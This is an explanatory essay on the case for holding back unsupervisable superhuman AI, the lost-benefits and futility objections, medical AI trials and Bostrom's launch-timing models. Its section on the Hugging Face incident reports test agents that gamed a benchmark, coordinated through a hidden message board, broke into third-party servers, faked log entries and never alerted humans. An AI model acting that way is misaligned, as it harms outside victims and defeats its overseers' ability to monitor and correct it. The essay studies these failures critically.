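# Lost benefits and competition as objections to holding back superhuman AI

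## What does holding back an AI that nobody can supervise mean, and what is said against it?

Holding back an artificial intelligence (AI), or restraint, means choosing not to build it, not to deploy it, or to build it more slowly than one could. The companies with the most capable systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are working towards AI that does most intellectual work better than any person. Their systems already work as agents, running commands, using software and pursuing a task for hours or days without a person directing each step. As agents improve, the people responsible for them may become unable to check what they do. Some researchers, including some at these companies, think nobody should deploy an AI that people can no longer check. Critics answer that waiting would mean lost lives and knowledge, or that it would be pointless because a less careful developer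 would go ahead anyway.

### An AI beyond supervision

An AI is unsupervisable if no person or human-run process can judge and correct its actions in time to prevent serious harm. Suppose a country hands its power grid's control software to an AI, which keeps rewriting the software to save fuel and avoid blackouts. The engineers might be unable to tell whether a change is safe because it rests on calculations none of them understands. They might need a week to judge each change, while the AI makes one every few seconds. Or they might recognize a dangerous change in time but be unable to stop it, because the AI controls the administrator accounts or the grid no longer runs without it.

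Failures of judgement, speed and control are separate, and any one of them is enough to prevent supervision. They also need different remedies. For example, a better off switch does not help engineers who cannot tell when to use it.

An AI can be far more skilled than people and still be supervisable. A chess program beats every human player, but a bad move hurts nobody and the owner can close the program. Supervisors also don't have to read everything themselves. The engineers can use other software, including other AI, to watch the grid, and they still control the process as long as they have good reason to trust that software. So the same model can be supervisable in one setting and not in another, depending partly on its job, its access, and who or what is watching it.

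### The argument for restraint

The case for holding back such an AI is short:

1. Whoever deploys an AI must be able to prevent or correct the serious harms it may cause.
2. Nobody can prevent or correct the serious harms of an unsupervisable AI.
3. Therefore nobody should deploy an unsupervisable AI.

Premise 1 requires that somebody be in a position to notice harm and act, which is less than a guarantee of safety. A drug company, for example, cannot foresee every side effect, but it can watch for them and recall the drug. At least one leading developer has endorsed something close to this premise. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) treated it as obvious that no one should deploy superintelligent systems, those more intelligent than the smartest humans, without being able to align and control them robustly, as Rediff (2025) reported. Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue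 what its developers intend.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, one should wait to build it until one knows how to do so without causing extinction. This argument depends on an estimate of how likely extinction is, whereas Premise 1 depends on whether anyone could repair the harm. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can therefore reject MIRI's argument but still needs to answer the one based on Premise 1.

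Premise 2 is true by definition. Whether a particular AI in a particular setting fits the definition is a factual question, and the developers' own testimony is some evidence on it. According to Outlook Business, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed. His statement suggests that capability is growing faster than the means of supervising it, though it is much weaker than a claim that today's systems cannot be supervised.

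### Ways of holding back

The word "deploy" hides some choices, because a developer can stop at several points.

A developer can decline to build the AI at all. OpenAI has said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce each more capable generation of AI by themselves, unless and until it can be done safely. A developer can also build a model but use it only for internal research. Or it can plan to release a model but pause training, or withhold the finished model, until the safety work is done. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026, when it suspended reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

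Pacing, the mildest form of holding back, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says training and technical progress would continue while companies took adequate time over safeguards and outside evaluators confirmed that they had done so.

How much is lost depends greatly on the form of holding back. A developer that never builds the AI gives up all the benefits it would have provided, while one that paces development loses time. An objection that is serious against a permanent refusal may be weak against a six-month delay.

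The argument above also has a gap, because it forbids deploying such a model but doesn't address building one. The gap matters because a model can do harm before its developer releases it, as events in July 2026 showed.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked them to do this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account of how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises reviewing the records. OpenAI published its own technical report and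 a summary the same day their account came out.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, intending to isolate them from the internet and from one another. About 95% of the agents that later caused the trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity filters switched off.

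Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one found that it could create folders in Artifactory, a software package store that all the agents shared, and that other agents could read the folder names. It named a folder with a request for help. Within hours more than 50 agents were using the folders as a message board, and by 13 July roughly 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They assigned tasks, set up mailboxes and pressed one another to give up their own runs for experiments that might help the rest.

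The agents did all this to get a passing score. They had worked out early on how to compute the flags, which would have been enough to pass. But some had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents spent days trying to deceive a grader that did not exist. That work led to the attack on Hugging Face, which was mainly a search for clues about how the grader operated.

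On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal its own files, and in the afternoon another agent got the servers to run its commands. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running code in a single container to administrator-level access on several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

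The agents had other targets besides Hugging Face. They had already taken over a workspace that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a staging post. They also used leaked credentials to store material in a stranger's account on another service. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, added that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part in the attack, and carried on. A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts searched for agents that thought of alerting a human. The search found between three and six, and none of them did so.

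The incident partly fits the definition of an unsupervisable AI, most clearly in the failure of judgement. Even with time to look afterwards, the investigators could not read the record themselves, because there were over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they say they could not rule out that it misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked, though all the fakes the investigators found were small tests.

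OpenAI was also far too slow. The alert that led it to the agents came on 19 July. Hugging Face had shut them out six days earlier and publicly announced the intrusion three days earlier.

The evidence on stopping the agents is mixed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an earlier message board, which the company erased without realizing its importance when it rebuilt Artifactory after an outage in early July. The agents had a new one within days. But once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they were able to stop it. On 20 July they blocked the test from running, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July they had stopped all use of the research model.

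A larger caveat is that the agents could probably have been supervised in July 2026, even though they were not. OpenAI states that the monitoring it has since put in place, which scans agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate in hindsight, about an incident it had studied closely, and such monitoring works only while agents write their plans down, as these agents mostly did. But if the estimate is even roughly right, supervision was possible at the time.

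The episode complicates the argument about restraint because OpenAI had no plans to release the main model. Keeping the model in-house looked like a form of restraint, but it did not protect Hugging Face, because the testing itself gave the model a route to the outside world. Anyone who accepts premise 1 for deployment has reason to extend it to any use in which an AI could reach other people's systems. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranked the episode among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI. That may sound excessive given how little lasting damage the episode did, but it did turn supervision from a thought experiment into a practical problem.

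### The two objections

According to the lost-benefits objection, restraint is wrong because it delays or gives up cures, knowledge and the chance to save lives. People who make this objection can fully accept premise 2, that the AI is dangerous and nobody could correct it if it went wrong. They dispute premise 1, arguing that being able to correct harm is valuable but that a large enough benefit can outweigh its absence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching such an AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Amodei, who wants to slow down, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would harm people whose diseases could have been cured.

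The futility objection is that restraint achieves nothing, or does harm, because rivals will build the AI anyway. Someone who raises it can accept both premises and dispute only the use of the conclusion as advice to any one developer. "Nobody should deploy this" would keep the world safe if everybody obeyed, but a company or country decides only for itself. If it holds back and a rival deploys the same AI some months later, the harm happens anyway. In a harsher version, restraint makes things worse because it leaves the most powerful AI to whoever cares least about safety or, in the case that worries Amodei, to authoritarian governments.

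Employees of leading AI companies acknowledge the pressure behind this objection. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 of them, observes that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down together.

A person can hold either objection without the other. Someone who expects nothing but disaster from an unsupervisable AI might still think it useless to abstain, because rivals would build it. Someone who is sure that restraint would work might reject it because the world would go without the cures the AI could bring. The two objections are in slight tension, since one developer's restraint does not deprive the world of much if rivals are certain to build the AI anyway.

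Pachocki has described an argument that draws on both objections. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. The benefit is protection, which is urgent because other people's AI will exist whatever OpenAI does. He accepts the need but adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

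## What would be lost by waiting, and how much of it needs such an AI?

The strength of the lost-benefits objection depends on how much good an unsupervisable AI would do and how much of that good people could get from AI they can still check. Most of the argument concerns medicine, because people die when medical advances are delayed.

### The largest claims

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the fullest argument that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He imagines an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, runs in millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that it would achieve in five to ten years the biological progress that would otherwise take 50 to 100. It might then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, reduce cancer deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and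 double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

Amodei thinks that more than half of biology's progress comes from a few powerful discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about CRISPR as part of bacteria's immune systems since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that cleverer researchers could have realized this much sooner, and that many such discoveries remain to be made. Since most of them don't depend on one another, copies of an AI could pursue them all at once and make them ten times as often.

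The CRISPR example is suggestive, but it relies on hindsight. We now know which overlooked idea was worth pursuing, but we don't see the equally promising ones that would have failed. Amodei himself says his list has no rigorous method behind it and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar forecast with a different argument. Worldwide research effort is growing by less than 5% a year, and the paper argues that AI's contribution is growing so much faster that it will soon drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. But it expects a smaller speed-up in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. So the general case for very fast progress is weaker in medicine than in, say, mathematics.

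### What a year's delay would cost

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. OpenAI attributes 74% of deaths, or about 46 million a year, to cancer, heart disease, stroke, diabetes and other noncommunicable diseases.

A year's delay would not cost all those lives, because no AI would prevent every death and no treatment reaches everybody at once. Consider the ten years after the date on which the AI could have launched. If the launch slips by a year, the AI has nine years of effect in that period instead of ten. The year that drops out is in effect the tenth, when its treatments would have spread furthest. The cost of the delay over the decade is therefore the number of deaths the treatments would have prevented in year ten:

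deaths from a one-year delay = 62 million × *s* × *r*

Here *s* is the share of all deaths that the treatments would prevent if everyone who needed them had them, and *r* is the fraction of those people who have them in year ten.

| Share of deaths preventable (*s*) | Everyone has access (*r* = 1) | Half have access (*r* = 0.5) | One in ten has access (*r* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 million | 3.1 million | 0.6 million |
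| 50% | 31 million | 16 million | 3.1 million |
| 70% | 43 million | 22 million | 4.3 million |

The bottom row roughly corresponds to AI preventing 95% of deaths from noncommunicable disease. The largest figure in the table is about 70 times the smallest, so any single estimate of the lives lost to delay depends on some strong assumptions. Still, 600,000 deaths would be a terrible loss if the delay achieved nothing.

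These figures count deaths rather than years of life lost. Everyone saved will later die of something else, and a child saved from malaria gains far more time than a 90-year-old who survives heart failure. The formula also assumes that each year's delay in the AI delays treatments by a year. If researchers already had more promising drugs than they could test, the AI's ideas would also have had to wait for testing, so the delay would do less harm.

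Amodei is one of the people who expect most from AI, yet he thinks some delay is worthwhile, at least if existing models remain in use meanwhile. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits, but still wants to slow it down. In his earlier essay, he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment.

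A more basic limitation of the table is that it compares the AI with nothing. If a supervised AI would have found the same drug by the same date, holding back the unsupervisable one would not delay that drug.

### What supervised AI already does

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have run randomized trials in both. The largest of the breast screening trials took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the normal procedure or screening with AI. The AI sorted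 the scans by risk, sending low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them to look at.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers found at screening or within the next two years, compared with 73.8% for screening without AI. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. An earlier analysis found that radiologists had 44% less reading work with AI, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

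The trial mainly tested whether AI would let more cancers slip through and appear between screenings. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Gommers and colleagues report that the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer of these cancers to 18% more, so ecancer goes too far in presenting it as a 12% reduction. The range was enough to pass the trial's test, which required AI to be no more than 20% worse. The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and these results concern cancers found rather than deaths prevented.

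Microsoft's diagnosis study, published in *Science* in October 2026, has more striking numbers but weaker evidence of benefit to patients. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts with a little information about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

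All of this happened in a simulation. The physicians were generalists working alone, while MAI-DxO consists of several AI agents that confer much like a panel of doctors (Fox News, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*, 2026). A panel of specialists might have done much better than 36%. A correct diagnosis in a simulation also doesn't show that a patient would have recovered. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, but EconoTimes notes that the company has given no start date.

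Still, the two studies show that a system can beat most doctors at a difficult task and remain supervisable, because it gives a diagnosis that a doctor can question and test before anyone acts on it. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist looked at every scan. These gains are available now, and holding back AI that cannot be supervised would not affect them.

They are also much smaller than what Amodei hopes for. Both systems help doctors use existing medicine, and finding a tumour earlier is different from curing advanced cancer. Neither study is evidence that superhuman AI would discover cures, or that supervised AI could discover the same ones.

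### Trials, factories and hospitals

A new drug has to pass clinical trials before it helps many people, and those take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI. Then somebody has to manufacture it, which is easy enough for a pill. But some of the cell therapies Amodei admires require technicians to remove a patient's immune cells, alter them and put them back. The treatment still has to reach people. A measles vaccine has existed since 1963, yet the World Health Organization estimates that measles still kills around 100,000 people a year. More intelligence would not have saved most of them, because they lacked money, clinics and trust.

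Hospitals can also be slow to adopt AI itself, sometimes for good reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that where safety matters, adoption lags decades behind invention. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) that missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

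Amodei agrees that such limits exist, and his list includes the speed of cells and animals, missing data, and laws. But he thinks better AI would loosen many of them, including the length of trials. Most new drugs work only slightly better than what doctors already have, and it takes a very large trial to distinguish a slight improvement from luck. Suppose half the patients with some disease die within a year. A trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a drug that reduces deaths to 45%. If the drug reduces deaths to 10%, the trial needs only about 17 in each group. So if an AI designed much better drugs, much smaller trials could show that they work. Amodei also points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months.

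In a later interview he speculated that trials might take one year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that a lack of intelligence is rarely among the most significant barriers to progress. The vaccines are evidence for her view as well as his. Even in a pandemic, the US regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the final trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests the delay may have been due to a rule that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. That rule would have applied to a better vaccine too. Small trials are also bad at revealing rare harms, however well the drug works, and some effects take a long time to appear. A drug against ageing might need decades of follow-up unless researchers find a measurement that predicts its effects early.

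The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people who expect superintelligence to cure nearly everything ignore clinical trials, while their opponents treat the trials as settling the question. Because the researchers expect human and organizational change to determine how quickly AI has effects, they would instead ask how to make drug testing faster, for example by simulating some of it on computers or by reforming the regulators.

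This description of the problem seems right to me, and it weakens the lost-benefits objection, because governments can begin shortening trials and building factories while developers hold back the most powerful AI. Much of that work would save lives with the drugs people already have. If the AI arrived later but its drugs then got through trials and production faster, the delay would do less harm than the table suggests, and possibly none. This depends on someone using the pause to do that work.

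### Checking the work without trusting the author

People can verify some results without understanding or trusting whoever or whatever produced them. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. Mathematicians can write theorems and proofs in a programming language called Lean. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the kernel could check them without anyone knowing how the system found them.

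A person still has to check that the AI has proved the intended theorem, because it could prove something that looks right but uses a slightly different definition. This check is usually small, since a statement may fit on a page while its proof runs to thousands of lines. The kernel also has to run where the AI cannot tamper with it. An AI that controlled the computer running Lean could fake a verdict instead of finding a proof, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days trying to deceive a grader.

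Drugs can be put through the same kind of check, though it is slower and less certain. Doctors randomly choose which patients get the drug, then compare what happens to the two groups. The comparison works whether a chemist or an AI designed the molecule or someone found it by accident. Doctors also don't need to know how the drug works. They prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane explained its mechanism in 1971.

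People can therefore supervise an AI that only supplies proofs or molecules for testing. AI used this way could produce much of the knowledge and many of the cures cited in the lost-benefits objection.

The condition that the AI does nothing else is hard to meet, though. The Hugging Face agents had a task with an easily checked answer, and the harm came from what they did while looking for it. Checking can catch a bad answer, but it doesn't protect people from an AI that breaks into their computers while looking for a good one.

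### Where checking fails

Strategic advice is hard to check, even afterwards. If a government asks an AI whether to sign a treaty, the consequences of its decision may take ten years to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice. An AI much cleverer than its readers could probably write a convincing case for either option.

Long autonomous projects pose a different problem, because each step can look harmless even when the whole project isn't. Amodei's hopes depend heavily on such projects. He describes a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, rather than a tool that only analyses data. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended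 AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That may change quickly, but it suggests that AI is currently most useful for tasks where people can easily check its work.

Even a good trial can miss side effects. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 2,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 22% chance of seeing no such death, and if 100 million people then take the drug, 50,000 of them die. A five-year trial will also miss any harm that takes ten years to appear. With an ordinary drug, such harm is bad luck, but if an AI designed the drug and nobody can tell what that AI is aiming at, the harm might be deliberate. An engineered virus that spreads by itself is more dangerous still because, unlike a drug, it can't be withdrawn.

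Much of Amodei's list may not need an AI that people can't supervise, because people can test most of the products, such as vaccines, drugs and microscopes. The research process is harder to oversee, but people could approve it in stages, and when experiments are slow, the reviews add relatively little time. If a round of laboratory work takes three weeks and a review takes two days, the reviews lengthen the project by about 10%.

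Giving reviewers two days solves the problem of their being too slow, but it doesn't help if they can't understand the AI's reason for an experiment. There would also be too few reviewers if a million copies of the AI ran projects in parallel. Some of the predicted speed-up probably depends on giving up supervision, although nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### Settling for a limited AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues want to avoid the problem by designing a different kind of AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. A researcher could ask how likely a compound is to shrink a tumour and then decide what to do. The system could also estimate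 the chance that another AI agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that it is dangerous to combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. He wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of these traits, and he expects those tools to provide most of what people want from AI, including medical advances.

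AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is good evidence that this can work. It is superhuman, narrow and passive, and laboratories can check its predictions by measurement. Even Amodei cites it as a proof of principle for AI in biology, though he calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

The usual reply is that limited systems would be slower or less capable. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that an AI that can act and choose what to learn from will outperform one that only answers questions. The limits may also be easy to remove. Someone could ask a Scientist AI for the most useful next experiment, have a robot carry it out, feed back the result and repeat, which would make the question-answerer part of an agent. Bengio and his colleagues offered a research plan rather than a finished system, so how much slower or less capable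 it would be was guesswork.

Slower discovery need not delay treatment by the same proportion. Suppose an unsupervisable AI would find a set of treatments in one year and a limited AI would find them in four. If trials take 7.5 years in both cases, patients would get the treatments after 8.5 years with the unsupervisable AI and 11.5 with the limited one. Discovery would take four times as long with the limited AI, but the total wait would be about a third longer.

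A three-year delay would still lead to about 93 million deaths if the treatments could prevent half of all deaths and reached everyone. That is the loss from relying on the best AI that people can supervise instead of an unsupervisable one, which is the comparison the lost-benefits objection needs. Bostrom's model of when to launch is about whether avoiding such a loss could justify a risk to everyone alive.

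## How much risk could the lost benefits justify for people alive today?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when people alive today should want someone to launch a superintelligence that might kill them all. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. In his simplest models, only those people's remaining life expectancy matters.

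Bostrom thinks building superhuman AI is more like having risky heart surgery than playing Russian roulette, the comparison opponents often make. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but he points out that everyone alive is going to die anyway, most of them within decades. A patient with severe heart disease might live for several more months without a bypass operation, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of death that day, but success would bring many more years in better health. A sensible patient might accept the operation, or might postpone it if a better surgeon were about to arrive.

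### Launching now or never

The first model leaves out timing, so people either launch the AI today or never launch it. Bostrom assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without the AI, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). With the AI, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

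Let *x* be the catastrophe probability, which here means the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The general version of the threshold is

*x* < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without the AI and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch. Someone with a constant yearly chance *m* of dying lives 1/*m* more years on average, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If q₀ and q₁ are equal, they cancel out and the threshold is 97%. If life after the launch is ten times as good, the threshold rises to 99.7%.

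The threshold is much lower if the AI extends lives by less. If success adds only 20 years, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Amodei's guess of a 150-year lifespan would leave the average person about 117 more years, for a threshold of about 66%. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and suicides. That is fair if it has already ended ageing, but it is less certain that it could end ageing in the first place.

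A 97% risk is only the break-even point, where launching leaves life expectancy at 40 years and gains nothing. At a 90% risk, life expectancy rises to 140 years, but that is the average of a 90% chance that everyone dies at once and a 10% chance of living 1,400 years. If the risk is below 97%, launching now is better than never launching, but launching later might be better still, and so might relying on AI that people can supervise.

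The break-even risk is much lower if a supervised AI could provide the same benefits later. In the earlier example, a limited AI finds the same treatments three years later than an unsupervisable one. Holding back the unsupervisable AI then means three more years of deaths, instead of leaving everyone to age and die as they do now. With Bostrom's death rate, this lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 7%. If the delay were 30 years instead of three, the break-even risk would be about 51%. Neither the 7% nor the 51% is in his paper, and both assume that the limited AI is harmless and eventually succeeds. The 97% is so high largely because it compares the launch with a world in which nobody ever cures ageing.

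### When another year of waiting pays

Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the catastrophe probability, but some people die before the launch. If the launch comes after *t* years, the average person can expect to live

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−m₀*t*)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀*t*) × (1 − *x*(*t*)) / m₁

more years. The first term counts the ordinary years before the launch. In the second, e^(−m₀*t*) is the chance of still being alive at the launch, 1 − *x*(*t*) is the chance that it goes well, and 1/m₁ is the 1,400 years that follow if it does.

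A simple rule for waiting follows from this formula, although the paper does not state it in this form. Waiting one more year gives a person about one more ordinary year of life. But the person has a chance m₀ of dying during that year, and so of missing a launch worth (1 − *x*)/m₁ years on average. If the catastrophe probability meanwhile falls by *d*, that is worth *d*/m₁ years. Waiting therefore pays if

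1 + *d*/m₁ > m₀(1 − *x*)/m₁

Multiplying through by m₁ and rearranging gives

*d* > m₀(1 − *x*) − m₁

So another year is worthwhile as long as the catastrophe probability is falling by more than m₀(1 − *x*) − m₁ a year.

If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, someone who dies while waiting loses an 80% chance of 1,400 years of life, or 1,120 expected years. A 2.5% chance of dying during a one-year wait is therefore an expected loss of 28 years, or 27 after subtracting the ordinary year gained. Each percentage point cut from the risk adds 14 expected years, so the risk must fall by about 1.9 percentage points during the year to make the wait worthwhile.

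However, a death rate of 2.5% is much too high for the next few years. It would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but only about 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Putting 0.75% into the rule lowers the break-even from 1.9 to about 0.5 percentage points a year. The 0.5 figure is a check on the paper and is not one of its results.

The lower figure, 0.5, is closer to the truth for a delay of a few years but would be too low for a delay of several decades. Few people die in any one year because the world's population is fairly young, but the death rate of the people alive today will climb as they age. Bostrom's constant death rate of 1/40 gives them the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths early and too few late.

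To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share *g* of the remaining risk each year. If the risk today is p₀, then *x*(*t*) = p₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The best wait is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[p₀(m₀ + *r*) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now. Under the formula, it is best to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + *r*), shown in the last column of the table.

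| Remaining risk removed each year | Wait if risk today is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | Launch once risk is down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none | none | none | none | 97% |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

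The waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with one correction. The paper prints 14.3 years for a risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, but its formula gives about 31 years.

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. If the work is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the danger stays about the same.

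The table also shows why a risk below 97% is not enough to justify launching immediately. At a risk of 50%, an immediate launch gives the average person an expected 700 more years of life, far above the 40 expected without a launch. But if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting 9.4 years raises the figure to about 910. The launch would still have a 19% chance of killing everyone, but under the formula the expected gain in years outweighs that risk.

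Correcting for today's death rate also lengthens the best wait here. With a risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait in the table is eight months. But if the death rate of people alive today stayed at or below 1.5%, twice its present level, they would do better to wait at least five years. The same correction lowers the break-even for a three-year wait for supervised AI from about 7% to about 2%.

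### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

So far a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about later years simply because they are later, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a year today. (The chance of dying before then is a separate matter, which the model already includes.)

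With a discount rate ρ, an average of 1/*m* more years counts as 1/(*m* + ρ). At 3%, the 1,400 years shrink to about 33 and the 40 years to about 18. The break-even risk in the choice between building superhuman AI now and never building it falls from 97% to about 44%. Discounting also makes it worth waiting longer, because it shrinks the distant reward for success much more than the near years that people would lose in a catastrophe.

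A better quality of life after the launch favors launching sooner, since each year of waiting is a year of the worse life. But with 3% discounting and safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34%, because a short wait would improve the chance of getting that life.

The effect of the discount rate depends on how good life is after the launch. With a risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life after the launch is no better than life now. If it is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. A higher discount rate gives less weight to the distant future, which favors waiting, but it also gives people more reason to want a better life to start soon.

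The last adjustment is for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even though their average remaining lifespan would be the same as if they refused. Bostrom represents this by giving each extra year less value than the one before. In his formula, *u*(*y*) = *y*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), *y* is the total amount of life after the other adjustments, and a higher γ means more caution. His main value of γ, 0.26, comes from research in health economics. With that value, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much.

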